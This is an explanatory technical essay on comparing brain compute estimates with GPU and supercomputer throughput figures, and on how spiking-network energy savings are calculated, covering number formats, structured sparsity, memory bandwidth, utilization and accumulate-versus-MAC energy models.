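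| Rule | 1-bit weights | 5-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted, one operation per event | 1e14 | 1e14 | 1e14 |
| Linear | 1e14 | 5e14 | 8e14 |
| Product, 1-bit spikes | 1e14 | 5e14 | 8e14 |
| Product, rates as wide as the weights | 1e14 | 2.5e15 | 6.4e15 |
| Threshold of 64 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full formula, 1-bit spikes | 1.3e15 | 2.1e15 | 2.7e15 |
| Full formula, rates as wide as the weights | 1.3e15 | 4.5e15 | 9e15 |

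With 1-bit spikes, the linear and product rules agree, because multiplying the weight's width by 1 leaves it unchanged. In long multiplication, a 1-bit operand produces only one row, so the multiplication itself requires no addition. Squaring the weight's width for a spiking model therefore overstates the arithmetic by a factor of 5 at 5 bits and 8 at 8 bits.

Under the full formula, narrow weights reduce the operation count less than the bare rules suggest. With 1-bit spikes, going from 8-bit to 1-bit weights only halves the count, because a neuron must still add up about a thousand inputs. The formula probably overstates the addition needed in a brain, where few of those inputs are active at the same time. It also leaves out everything the neuron does after adding up its inputs.

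These totals mean little until a machine has been counted by the same rule. At 8 bits, the H100 does about 9.9e14 MACs per second. If each synaptic event is one MAC with both operands at the stated width, the brain's events amount to the following share of the chip's peak:

| Brain operand width | Unadjusted | Linear rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 bits | 10% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
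| 1 bit | 10% | 1.3% | 0.16% |

At 8 bits, both sides have the same width, so neither rule changes the share. At 1 bit, the linear and product rules differ by a factor of 8. The correct column depends on the purpose of the comparison. The unadjusted 10 percent is best in every row for estimating how many chips it would take to run the model, because a chip whose narrowest format is 8 bits has to store a 1-bit weight in 8 bits and gains no speed. The adjusted shares would be relevant to a chip built for the narrower width.

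If each event counts as one 8-bit MAC, 1e14 events per second are 100 MacTOPS, or 2 × 100 × 8 = 1,600 TPP, which is again about 10 percent of the H100's rating.

### Width is not information

The 5-bit figure for a synapse reflects the roughly 26 synaptic strengths that neuroscientists can distinguish, whereas the 8-bit figure for a chip is the space it sets aside for a number. If a program stored the same 26 strengths in a 32-bit format, the linear rule's count would rise by a factor of 6.4 and the product rule's by a factor of 41, but the model would give the same output and its synapses would hold no more information.

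Artificial networks can also carry much less information than their formats allow. In *QONNX*'s samples, a network with 1-bit weights and activations correctly classifies 84 percent of images on CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten kinds of object, and a 2-bit version classifies 89 percent. The digit-recognition network gets 93 percent right at 1 bit and 97 percent at 2 bits. These tests are easy by current standards, but the results suggest that a similar network in a 16-bit format would have many bits per weight that the task hardly needs.

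The gap between bits used and information carried is even larger for signals between neurons. A program that records once per millisecond whether a neuron has fired uses 1 bit per record. If the neuron fires once per second on average, each record carries at most about 0.011 bits of information, because almost every record shows that the neuron did not fire.

Comparing 5 bits of information per synapse with 16 bits of storage per machine weight therefore understates the brain's figure. One remedy is to use storage widths for both, with the brain's width set by the format a working simulation would need. That format is likely to be wider than 5 bits, and the neuron's running total has to be wider still. With 5-bit weights and 1,024 inputs, the total can need 15 bits.

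The other remedy is to estimate the information in both the brain and the machine, which requires finding out how few bits the machine's weights can use before its performance suffers. The product rule is unsuitable for this estimate because it measures the circuitry needed to multiply two numbers. It counts the multiplication of two 5-bit numbers as 25 bit-operations, although together the numbers contain at most 10 bits of information.

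## Reading a chip's peak throughput figure

The calculations above used 989 trillion operations per second as the H100's 16-bit rate. Nvidia's product page lists 989 trillion only for another format, TF32, and gives the 16-bit rate as 1,979 trillion. The page lists eight rates, from 34 trillion to 3,958 trillion. Each is a peak throughput, which the chip would reach if its arithmetic units did useful work on every clock cycle.

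### The H100, line by line

The table shows how to read the rates for the SXM version of the chip, which are in trillions of operations per second. Nvidia marks the figures in the last four rows with an asterisk.

| Line on the page | Bits per input | Unit | Listed rate | Dense rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | Vector | 34 | 34 |
| FP64 Tensor Core | 64 | Tensor | 67 | 67 |
| FP32 | 32 | Vector | 67 | 67 |
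| TF32 Tensor Core* | 32 stored, 19 used | Tensor | 989 | 495 |
| BFLOAT16 and FP16 Tensor Core* | 16 | Tensor | 1,979 | 989 |
| FP8 Tensor Core* | 8 | Tensor | 3,958 | 1,979 |
| INT8 Tensor Core* | 8 (integer) | Tensor | 3,958 | 1,979 |

The H100 has 16,896 vector units for 32-bit numbers, and each completes one MAC per clock cycle at 1.98 billion cycles per second. Together they complete 33.5 trillion MACs per second. Nvidia lists the rate as 67 trillion operations per second because it counts each MAC as two operations. A program that only adds, as in the simplest model of a synaptic event, gets half the listed rate.

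Tensor cores only multiply matrices (grids of numbers), but they do it much faster than the vector units. The H100 has 528 of them, each capable of 512 16-bit MACs per tick at 1.83 billion ticks per second. With each MAC counted as two operations, their combined peak is 989 trillion operations per second. The vector units peak at about 134 trillion for the same 16-bit arithmetic, so a program whose work can't be arranged as matrix multiplication has a peak about seven times lower.

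TF32 figures are easy to mistake for full 32-bit throughput. The format stores numbers in 32 bits, but the multiplier uses only 19 of them, which gives about as many significant digits as half precision. Nvidia advertises a TF32 rate of "one petaflop" (1e15 operations per second) on its page for "single-precision matrix-multiply operations", and "single-precision" normally means 32-bit arithmetic. The chip's rate in full 32-bit arithmetic is 67 trillion operations per second, about a fifteenth of that.

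The name "H100" covers several products. The peak 16-bit rate with sparsity is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for the SXM version, 1,671 trillion for the NVL and 1,513 trillion for the PCIe card.

### Structured sparsity

The footnote on Nvidia's data sheet explains the asterisk: the marked rates are "with sparsity" and are half as high without it. The sparsity in question is a fixed pattern called 2:4, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. It works as follows:

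1. Take four trained weights, such as 0.8, −0.1, 0.05 and 0.6. The software sets the two smallest to zero, leaving 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.6.
2. It stores only 0.8 and 0.6, plus two bits for each to record its position. With 16-bit weights, the group shrinks from 64 bits to 36.
3. Four inputs arrive, say 2, 5, 1 and 3. The chip uses the stored positions to pick out the first and last.
4. It does two MACs, 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4, and moves on to the next group.

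A dense calculation would take four MACs for the group, but the chip performs only two and finishes in half the time. The sparse rating counts all four, so it is twice the dense rating even though the circuits do the same number of multiplications per second.

Removing weights also changes the answer, here from 2.95 to 3.4, so developers usually train the network further to let the remaining weights compensate. A network whose weights don't fit the pattern runs at the dense rate.

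The brain's sparsity comes from inactive synapses rather than zero weights. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, between 99.9 and 99.99 percent of synapses receive no spike in any given millisecond, and a different set is active a moment later. The 2:4 pattern removes weights permanently, and at most half of all weights count as skipped. For a neuron with 1,000 synapses, one of which receives a spike in a given millisecond, a dense matrix calculation does 1,000 MACs, a 2:4 calculation does 500 and an event-driven program does one addition.

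A chip's dense rating counts the multiplications it performs, so it corresponds to an event-driven count of the brain. A sparse rating also counts skipped work, as a clock-driven count of the brain does. Counting skipped work doubles the chip's figure but multiplies the brain's by 1,000 to 10,000, so it is much safer to compare a dense rating with an event-driven count.

### The Rubin and its 4-bit headline

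Nvidia's specifications for its newest data-centre chip, the Rubin, list 50 petaflops for "NVFP4 inference" (running a trained model) and 35 petaflops for "NVFP4 training". The footnotes show that the first figure is sparse and the second dense, so a model that runs without sparsity has a peak of 35 petaflops for inference as well as training.

NVFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format that can represent 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average. With a scale factor of 0.1, the chip would store a weight of 0.37 as 4, which represents 0.4.

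Halving the sparse rate gives the dense rate for the H100, but for the Rubin it would give 25 petaflops instead of 35. The newer chip also handles sparsity differently. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes an "adaptive" scheme that still uses a 2:4 format and skips near-zero values while a model is running. Developers switch it on with a software flag, and Nvidia claims that most models need no further training. Nvidia supports this with its own benchmark results and a pair of nearly identical images, which ServeTheHome calls "just one handpicked data point".

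Comparisons between chip generations can mix sparse and dense rates. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes Rubin's 50 and 35 petaflops as 5 and 3.5 times the performance of Blackwell, the previous generation. Both ratios imply a Blackwell rate of 10 petaflops, which is its dense rate. The 3.5-fold figure therefore compares two dense rates, but the fivefold figure compares Rubin's sparse rate with Blackwell's dense rate. Blackwell's sparse rate is 20 petaflops, so the improvement for sparse arithmetic is 2.5-fold.

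The Rubin's dense rate is 17.5 petaflops at 8 bits and only 4 at 16 bits. Halving the width therefore more than quadruples the speed, where on the H100 it doubled it. (Total processing performance, which hardly depended on the width for the H100, is 140,000 at 4 or 8 bits and 64,000 at 16.)

A chip's peak rate for 64-bit numbers can also come from arithmetic on narrower ones. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* reproduces an earlier Nvidia table with two 64-bit rates for the Rubin: 33 trillion operations per second in general and 200 trillion for matrix multiplication. The higher rate relies on emulation, in which software splits each 64-bit number into narrower pieces, multiplies those on the tensor cores and combines the results. Each 64-bit multiplication counts once toward the rating, however many narrower ones it required. Nvidia's current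 page lists only the 33 trillion figure.

### How many chips equal a brain

Dividing 1e15 operations per second, Carlsmith's central estimate, by each rate gives the number of chips that "equal a brain":

| Convention | H100s | Rubins |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, vector | 29 | 30 |
| 32-bit, vector | 15 | 7.7 |
| TF32, tensor, dense | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 16-bit, tensor, dense | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 16-bit, tensor, sparse | 0.51 | Not listed |
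| 8-bit, tensor, dense | 0.51 | 0.057 |
| 8-bit, tensor, sparse | 0.25 | Not listed |
| 4-bit, tensor, dense | Not supported | 0.029 |
| 4-bit, tensor, sparse | Not supported | 0.020 |

The number of H100s needed to match the brain figure varies by a factor of about 116. For the Rubin, the number ranges from 30 chips to a fiftieth of one, a factor of about 1,500. If the brain figure is in MACs, every entry doubles.

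Carlsmith had 8-bit operations in mind for synapses, so the 8-bit dense row is the closest match, at half an H100 or about a seventeenth of a Rubin. These figures hold only if tensor cores can do the work. An event-driven program adds up scattered weights, which suits the vector units better. The H100's vector units can do 33.5 trillion 32-bit additions per second, so 1e15 additions per second take 30 chips.

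The choice of format can also decide whether a machine passes a threshold. Nvidia rates a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubins at 2e21 sparse 4-bit operations per second, which is above the 1e21 that Carlsmith thinks the brain's abilities are unlikely to require. The data centre's ratings of 7e20 for dense 8-bit arithmetic and 1.6e20 for 16-bit are both below that threshold.

### Carlsmith's V100 and Fugaku

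Carlsmith compared his brain estimates with two machines available in 2020, the V100 (about 1e14 FLOP/s, roughly $10,000) and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku (about 4e17 FLOP/s, roughly $1 billion). He concluded that current computers covered the estimates he found most plausible. The brain estimates and the two mach
ine figures are in three different formats.

His brain figure assumes 8 bits. The V100's 1e14 can only be its tensor-core peak for 16-bit inputs, which is 125 trillion operations per second for the fastest common version. Its peak is 15.7 trillion at 32 bits and 7.8 trillion at 64 bits. Fugaku's 4e17 is a measured result from June 2020, when the machine achieved 416 petaflops on Linpack, a test that solves a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic.

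The table restates the comparison with theoretical peaks in one format at a time, using Fugaku's slightly larger final configuration.

| Format | V100 | Fugaku | V100s for 1e15 | Multiples of 1e15 in Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Carlsmith gives them | 1e14 | 4e17 | 10 | 400 |
| 64-bit | 7.8e12 | 5.4e17 | 128 | 540 |
| 32-bit | 1.57e13 | 1.07e18 | 64 | 1,070 |
| 16-bit | 1.25e14 | 2.15e18 | 8 | 2,150 |
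| 8-bit integer | 6.3e13 | 4.3e18 | 16 | 4,300 |

The V100 is slower at 8 bits than at 16 because its tensor cores don't accept 8-bit numbers. A program with 8-bit weights would run fastest if it converted them to 16 bits, so meeting Carlsmith's budget would take at least eight V100s.

His conclusion about Fugaku holds in every row, since even its 64-bit rate exceeds 1e17, the top of his main range. The V100's rate is well above the bottom of that range, 1e13, at 16 bits but just below it at 64 bits.

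The mismatch matters more for comparing the machines with each other. Carlsmith's figures make Fugaku 4,000 times as fast as a V100. In a single format it is about 17,000 times as fast at 16 bits and about 69,000 times at the other widths. Since it cost 100,000 times as much, the V100 appears to provide 25 times as much computing per dollar, but the advantage is about 6 at 16 bits and 1.5 at 64. (The price of Fugaku includes development and the whole system, while the price of the V100 is for the chip alone.)

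### Three rankings of supercomputers

Linpack scores determine the Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers. For a problem with *n* equations, the test credits the machine with about 2*n*³/3 operations and divides by the time taken. A newer test, HPL-MxP, allows mixed precision. The machine does most of the work with low-precision numbers, then repeatedly measures and corrects the remaining error until the answer is as accurate as 64-bit arithmetic would give. The test credits it with the same number of operations, but it finishes much sooner.

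A third test, HPCG, uses 64-bit numbers but resembles scientific programs that fetch a lot of data for each calculation. These are the scores of four machines in the June 2025 rankings, in petaflops:

| Machine | Linpack | HPL-MxP | HPCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 1,742 | 16,700 | 17.4 |
| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 11,400 | 14.1 |
| Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 11,600 | 5.6 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 2,000 | 16.0 |

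Frontier was ahead of Aurora on Linpack and slightly behind it on HPL-MxP. Fugaku was seventh on Linpack but second on HPCG, close behind a machine that scored four times as high on Linpack. Mixed precision raised the American machines' scores by factors of 8 to 11 and Fugaku's by only 4.5, because Fugaku has ordinary processors without tensor cores.

If we assume a brain performs 1e15 operations per second, El Capitan's throughput therefore equals that of 1,742, 16,700 or 17 brains, depending on the benchmark. Only the first two figures come from programs that keep the arithmetic units busy, and HPL-MxP, which gives 16,700, is the closer match to a brain model with narrow weights.

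### Why real programs fall short of the peak

Linpack is close to a best case. Supercomputers built from H100s achieve 55 to 59 trillion operations per second per chip on it, or 82 to 88 percent of the 64-bit tensor peak. Most programs achieve a much smaller share, often because the arithmetic units wait for data.

The H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so to reach its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, it must do about 295 operations for each byte it reads. When a language model with 16-bit weights writes text for one user, the chip reads two bytes for each weight and uses the weight in one MAC, which counts as two operations. That is one operation per byte, so the chip runs at 0.3 percent of its peak. When the chip serves many users at once, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them, so it needs roughly 300 users to reach its peak.

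Faster arithmetic makes the problem worse unless memory bandwidth grows as quickly. The Rubin reads 19.2 trillion bytes per second, almost six times as many as the H100, but it has to do about 1,800 operations per byte to reach its dense 4-bit rate. Each byte holds two 4-bit weights, which offsets part of this, but the chip still needs to serve about 450 users at once.

Utilization is the share of peak throughput that a program achieves. A result from April 2026 gives a rough idea of utilization when chips serve users. Nvidia cites a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which an H100 ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for about $0.09 per million tokens (short pieces of text). If an hour on the chip costs $2, that is about 6,200 tokens per second. The model uses 5.1 billion weights for each token, or about 10 billion operations, so the chip does about 63 trillion operations per second, 6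 percent of its dense 16-bit peak. This estimate scales with the assumed hourly price and leaves out some of the model's arithmetic.

Training uses the chips better, because it processes many texts at once. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported measurements from a training run on H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same tensor-core speeds for AI formats. Each chip averaged 432 trillion operations per second, or 43.7 percent of peak. By a stricter count, it averaged 385 trillion, or 38.9 percent. When the model compares the words in a text with each other, each word may draw only on earlier ones, so about half of the possible comparisons are unnecessary. The stricter count leaves them out.

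Both percentages are relative to the dense 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications at 8 bits. The same run achieved 19 to 22 percent of the 8-bit peak and about 10 percent of the sparse 8-bit rate on the product page. A utilization figure therefore needs to be reported with the number format of its peak, just as the peak itself does.

#### Memory for a model of the brain

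A model of the brain would strain memory even more. Suppose it has 1e14 synapses, each with an 8-bit weight and receiving one spike per second. The arithmetic takes only a tenth of an H100's 8-bit peak, as before, but reading a one-byte weight for each spike takes 1e14 bytes per second, which is the full bandwidth of 30 H100s. Storing the weights takes 100 terabytes, or 1,250 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. With Rubins, it would take about 5 chips to read the weights at that rate and about 350 to store them.

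The FLOP/s rating would thus underestimate the number of H100s needed by a factor of more than 10,000. The storage requirement also doesn't fall when neurons fire less often, because an inactive synapse's weight must still be stored.

Comparing communication capacity can also give a lower estimate for the brain. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith 2020) describes Christiano's loose estimate of how much information the brain can move and how far. He found the brain's capacity comparable to a V100's or lower, which suggests that 1e14 FLOP/s or less might be enough to match it. Carlsmith had not checked the estimate and thought that including memory and energy would complicate the argument. For example, a V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, a three-thousandth of what the model above needs.

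### What a throughput figure must state

The table sets out the particulars behind the Rubin's "50 petaflops" and how much the number can change when a reader assumes something else.

| Particular | For the Rubin's 50 petaflops | Effect of a different assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Each MAC counts as two | Factor of 2 |
| Number format | 4-bit floating point | Factor of 9 between dense 4-bit and 16-bit rates |
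| Arithmetic unit | Tensor cores | Factor of 7 for 16-bit arithmetic on the H100 |
| Treatment of zeros | Sparse | Factor of 1.4, or 2 on the H100 |
| Peak or measured | Theoretical peak | Factor of about 2.5 in DeepSeek's training run, by its own 16-bit measure |
| Amount of hardware | One chip | Factor of 72 for a rack |
| Memory | 288 gigabytes, read at 19.2 terabytes per second | Can outweigh all the others |
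| Date of the specification | October 2026 | Earlier specifications gave 22 terabytes per second for memory |

A brain estimate must also specify the first four details: what counts as an operation, how wide the numbers are, whether the model can run as matrix multiplications, and whether synapses that receive no spike are counted. Carlsmith's range doesn't determine which kind of arithmetic unit could run the model.

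## Costing spiking networks by accumulates and multiply-accumulates

The usual claim for brain-inspired hardware is that it saves energy. Researchers who design spiking neural networks mostly calculate energy use from operation counts instead of measuring it. Their standard calculation can give a spiking network a 20-fold or greater energy advantage over a conventional one. In models that also include memory, the advantage is about 8-fold in good cases and absent in many others.

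### The standard calculation

A spiking network processes each input over several time steps, and at each step a neuron either fires or stays silent. The standard calculation compares this network with a conventional one of the same structure:

1. Count the MACs the conventional network needs for one input. A layer with *m* inputs and *n* outputs needs *m* × *n*.
2. Multiply by the number of time steps, *T*, and by the firing rate, *f*, which here means the average number of spikes per neuron per time step. The result is the number of accumulates in the spiking network.
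3. Charge 4.6 picojoules for each MAC and 0.9 picojoules for each accumulate.

*Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) sets out these formulas for a single layer. For a deep network, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Training Full Spike Neural Networks via Auxiliary Accumulation Pathway*, reduce them to a ratio:

Spiking energy / conventional energy ≈ *T* × *f* × 0.9/4.6

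A conventional layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million MACs, which use 4.6 microjoules. If the spiking version runs for 4 steps and a tenth of its input neurons fire at each step, it needs 400,000 accumulates, which use 0.36 microjoules, about a thirteenth as much energy.

The two constants are Horowitz's 45-nanometre figures for 32-bit floating point, with the energy of a MAC taken as the sum of the energies of an addition and a multiplication. They are still standard. *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding* (2025) uses them, and so do two 2026 papers, *SpikeOPD*, on spiking language models, and *SpikeAD*, on detecting small objects. Both 2026 papers caution that their results are estimates of arithmetic energy, not measurements.

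Most papers count MACs rather than accumulates for layers whose inputs are ordinary numbers. *The Dormant Spiking Neuron* (2026), for example, counts MACs in the first layer and accumulates in the later ones. *SCINTILLA-SNN* (2026), which describes a network for predicting whether a tumour has invaded nearby nerves, also assigns auxiliary operations the energy of a MAC. The conventional version of this network would need 181 billion MACs, or 834 millijoules, and the spiking version needs 36 millijoules, a 23-fold saving. At 0.9 picojoules per accumulate, 36 millijoules is enough for at most 40 billion operations, so the spiking version skips at least 78 percent of the operations. That alone would reduce energy use by a factor of 4.5 or more, and the rest of the saving comes from accumulates using less energy than MACs.

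### The break-even point

The product *T* × *f* is the average number of times a neuron fires while the network processes one input. The spiking network uses less energy if

0.9 × *T* × *f* < 4.6, or *T* × *f* < 5.1

A neuron can fire at most once per step, so *T* × *f* can never exceed *T*. The formula therefore favours any spiking network that runs for five steps or fewer, even if every neuron fires at every step. Many recent spiking networks run for four steps.

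Readers who check a paper against this limit need to know the period over which it measures firing rate. *SpikeOPD* defines the rate *f* per time step, but some papers report spikes per neuron for the whole input, which is *T* × *f*. Multiplying that figure by *T* again would overstate the spiking network's energy by a factor of *T*.

The limit falls sharply once the calculation includes memory. Suppose each operation on either side also needs one read from a small on-chip memory, at 10 picojoules. The condition becomes

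(0.9 + 10) × *T* × *f* < 4.6 + 10, or *T* × *f* < 1.3

A read from a one-megabyte memory uses about 100 picojoules, which lowers the limit to 1.04. When memory reads account for most of the energy, an accumulate and a MAC use nearly the same amount, so the spiking network uses less energy only if it does fewer operations.

The number format matters too. The table applies the same two conditions to other entries in Horowitz's figures.

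| Format | MAC (pJ) | Accumulate (pJ) | Limit on *T* × *f*, arithmetic only | Limit with a 10 pJ read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| 16-bit floating point | 1.5 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 32-bit integer | 3.2 | 0.1 | 32 | 1.3 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.23 | 0.03 | 7.7 | 1.02 |
| 8-bit integer MAC, 32-bit floating-point accumulate | 0.23 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.94 |

*Federated Learning of Spiking Neural Networks under Heterogeneous Temporal Resolutions* (2026) uses the 32-bit integer energy figures, 3.1 picojoules for a multiplication and 0.1 for an addition. That choice alone makes the arithmetic limit six times the usual one. The age of the figures matters much less, since Jouppi and colleagues' 7-nanometre values lower the 32-bit floating-point limit only from 5.1 to 4.4.

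The last row compares networks that use different precisions. Conventional networks often run on 8-bit integers, and an 8-bit MAC uses about a quarter of the energy of a 32-bit floating-point accumulate. A spiking network with 32-bit weights would therefore have to average fewer than 0.26 spikes per neuron to use less energy. Using 8 bits in both networks restores the accumulate's relative advantage, but the saving per operation is only 0.2 picojoules, and reading an 8-bit weight takes 1.25 picojoules. *SpikeAD* reports its energy in 32-bit terms for comparison with earlier work, and discusses the narrower format for real hardware separately.

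### Work missing from the formula

The ratio also assumes that only spikes travel between layers. In many of the more accurate spiking networks, as Chen and colleagues point out, a block's output is added to its input before going on to the next block. If both contain a spike the sum is 2, so the next layer has to multiply. They therefore count the two kinds of operation separately:

Energy = *T* × (*f* × 0.9 × accumulates + 4.6 × MACs)

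Both counts here are for a single step with every input active. If a tenth of the connections in the earlier example, with 4 steps and a firing rate of 0.1, carry such sums, the energy rises from 0.36 to 2.2 microjoules because the MACs recur at every step. The advantage shrinks from 13-fold to about twofold.

This count also omits the computation within each neuron. In the common "leaky" model, each neuron multiplies its voltage by a constant at every step, whether or not any spikes arrive. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and a tenth of them fire, its accumulates use 90 picojoules per step and the leak adds about 5. If only a hundredth fire, the accumulates use 9 picojoules and the leak still adds about 5.

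The omission is larger for more elaborate neurons. *Fractional-Order Spiking Neural Network* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron whose voltage depends on a weighted sum of all its past inputs. Computing that sum directly over 100 steps takes about 5,000 multiplications per neuron, compared with 100 for an ordinary leak, although a shorter memory window would reduce the number. A formula that counts only synaptic accumulates gives both neurons the same energy if they receive the same number of spikes.

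### Models that include memory

In *To Spike or Not To Spike*, Ottati, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared chips by energy per inference, the energy needed to process one input completely, rather than by synaptic operations. They found little agreement on how to define a synaptic operation, and the unit tends to leave out reading and updating a neuron's voltage.

The model covers one output of a convolution, a common type of layer in image recognition, with 4,608 inputs and 8-bit weights. The spiking version reads every weight and a one-bit spike for each input, adds up the weights, and updates the neuron's voltage once. This uses 13.1 nanojoules per time step. The conventional version reads every weight and an 8-bit value for each input, and does a MAC for each pair, which uses 24.1 nanojoules.

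Arithmetic makes up about 1 percent of the first total and 4 percent of the second, so nearly all of the saving comes from reading one-bit inputs instead of 8-bit ones. It also lasts for only one step. A second step brings the spiking total to 26.2 nanojoules, which is more than the conventional network uses if both skip the same share of their inputs. (The model charges 2.5 picojoules per byte read, although 10 picojoules for eight bytes is 1.25. Correcting this roughly halves both totals but only raises their ratio from 1.8 to 1.9.)

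Lemaire, Novac and colleagues (2022), in *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency*, reached a much more favourable result. Their spiking hardware processes each spike as it arrives. It finds the neurons the spike affects, reads their voltages from memory, adds the weights and writes the voltages back. Each neuron's voltage is therefore read and written once for every spike it receives, whereas Ottati and colleagues count one read and one write per time step.

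Lemaire and colleagues trained both kinds of network on small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), spoken commands, and recordings of cars from an event camera, whose pixels send a signal only when the brightness changes. The spiking networks' neurons fired just 0.08 to 0.14 times per input, and the networks used between a sixth and an eighth of the conventional energy. These are the modelled figures for the photographs, with 32-bit integers at 45 nanometres:

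| Use of energy | Spiking (mJ) | Conventional (mJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing voltages | 1.12 | None |
| Reading weights | 0.46 | 5.59 |
| Reading inputs and writing outputs | 0.0008 | 6.09 |
| Arithmetic | 0.0024 | 1.29 |
| Total | 1.58 | 13.0 |

(The published conventional total is 12.4, but the listed parts and the published ratio of 8.2 both imply 13.0.) Working out addresses adds almost nothing. The standard formula counts only the arithmetic, which is less than 0.2 percent of the spiking network's energy.

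Nearly half of the conventional network's energy goes on inputs and outputs, because the energy model assumes there is no local cache and each input must be fetched again every time a calculation needs it. Leaving this traffic out for both networks would reduce the spiking network's energy advantage from 8.2 times to 4.4 times. The spiking network was also less accurate on the photographs, at 88.4 percent compared with 95.1 percent for the conventional one. The comparison on the event-camera recordings is fairer because both networks were about 93 percent accurate. The spiking network's advantage there was still eightfold.

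According to Castagnetti, Pegatoquet and Miramond's *All in One Timestep* (2025), a 2023 study by Dampfhoffer and colleagues estimated that synaptic operations use only 1 percent of the energy in a spiking version of VGG16, an image-recognition network. The study found that spiking networks on digital hardware save energy mainly by skipping work where there are no spikes, and very little by replacing MACs with accumulates. *Neuromorphic LiDAR-based Bird's Eye View Object Detection using Energy-efficient Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) still calls that replacement the fundamental energy advantage and puts it at 5.1-fold per active synaptic event.

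#### A conventional twin

Conventional networks can also skip zeros and use numbers with few bits, and a fair comparison has to allow them to. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, paired each spiking network with a conventional "twin". A spiking neuron can fire from 0 to *T* times over *T* steps, so the twin stores each activation in just enough bits to represent *T* + 1 values, which is 3 bits for five steps. In the main comparison, 80 percent of the twin's activations are zero, and it can skip them.

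The model uses energy figures for arithmetic in a 22-nanometre process and includes the energy needed to move signals between the cores of a chip. Sending a spike to a neighbouring core takes 3 picojoules, a figure based on Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi. Sending data in a dense stream takes 0.25 picojoules per bit, because the stream doesn't need separate routing information for every signal.

With five time steps, the spiking network is more efficient than its twin only if fewer than 5.7 percent of its neurons fire at each step, or 0.285 spikes per neuron per input. It needs at least 0.2, because a fifth of the twin's values are nonzero and each takes at least one spike to represent. The spiking network can therefore use up to about 1.4 spikes per nonzero value before it loses its advantage. This is close to the limit of 1.3 from the simple memory calculation above, though the two models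 count different things.

Yan and colleagues then measured the activity of real networks and put the results into the model. They ran VGG16 on two image datasets with three to eight time steps, which gave 12 pairs of twins. The spiking network used less energy than its twin in only one pair, with three steps on CIFAR-10, where it used 1.3 percent less and was 82 percent accurate. Five steps raised the accuracy to 92 percent, but the spiking network then used 1.4 times as much energy as its twin.

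All these limits can be expressed as spikes per neuron per input:

| Model | Conventional network it assumes | Spiking network wins below |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 32-bit floating point, no zeros skipped | 5.1 |
| Standard formula plus a 10 pJ read | The same | 1.3 |
| Ottati and colleagues | 8-bit, no zeros skipped | 1.8 |
| Lemaire and colleagues | 32-bit integer, no zeros skipped, no cache | About 0.65 to 0.9 |
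| Yan and colleagues | 1 to 3 bits, 80 percent zeros | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The entry for Lemaire and colleagues assumes that the spiking network's energy is proportional to its spike count. They also cite a limit of 1.72 from Davidson and Furber's detailed 2021 model.

The brain is well below all of these. Its neurons average 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so each fires 0.01 to 0.1 times in the roughly 100 milliseconds people need to recognise an image. Spiking networks that fire as rarely would win in every row. Two of Lemaire and colleagues' networks fired this rarely, at 0.08 spikes per input for the event-camera recordings and 0.10 for the photographs. The networks that Yan and colleagues measured fired more often, between 0.16 and 0.88 times per input, and their accuracy fell when they had few steps.

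Sparsity helps less in training. *SATA* (2022) found that training a spiking network for eight time steps took 1.27 times as much energy as training a conventional one. Skipping zeros narrowed the gap in arithmetic from 3.28-fold to 1.19-fold, but hardly reduced the energy used for memory.

#### Adjusting for what a network can represent

Two networks with the same structure may not be equally capable. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs* (Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok, 2026) therefore compares the energy use of time-series networks after adjusting for expressivity, the variety of functions a network could represent. It measures expressivity by the number of regions into which a network can divide its possible inputs. With *w* neurons per layer, the upper bound is 2^(*Lw*) for a conventional network of *L* layers and 2^(*Tw*) for a spiking network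 that runs for *T* steps. The paper divides each network's energy by the exponent, *Lw* or *Tw*.

Their energy model measures energy in units of one 32-bit addition. A multiplication uses 4 units and a memory access uses 5. A MAC with four memory accesses therefore uses 25 units and an accumulate with three uses 16, so the ratio is 1.6 instead of 5.1.

The spiking network uses less energy per unit of expressivity if it is wide enough, if enough of its neurons are silent, or if the conventional network needs enough layers. In one of their settings, both networks have 15 neurons per layer. The conventional network has five layers, while the spiking network has one layer and runs for 100 steps with half its neurons silent. Their formulas give about 1.45 million units of energy for the spiking network and 101,000 for the conventional one, a ratio of about 14. The exponents used to compare expressivity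 are 1,500 and 75, so the spiking network is 20 times as expressive by their measure and uses 28 percent less energy per unit of expressivity.

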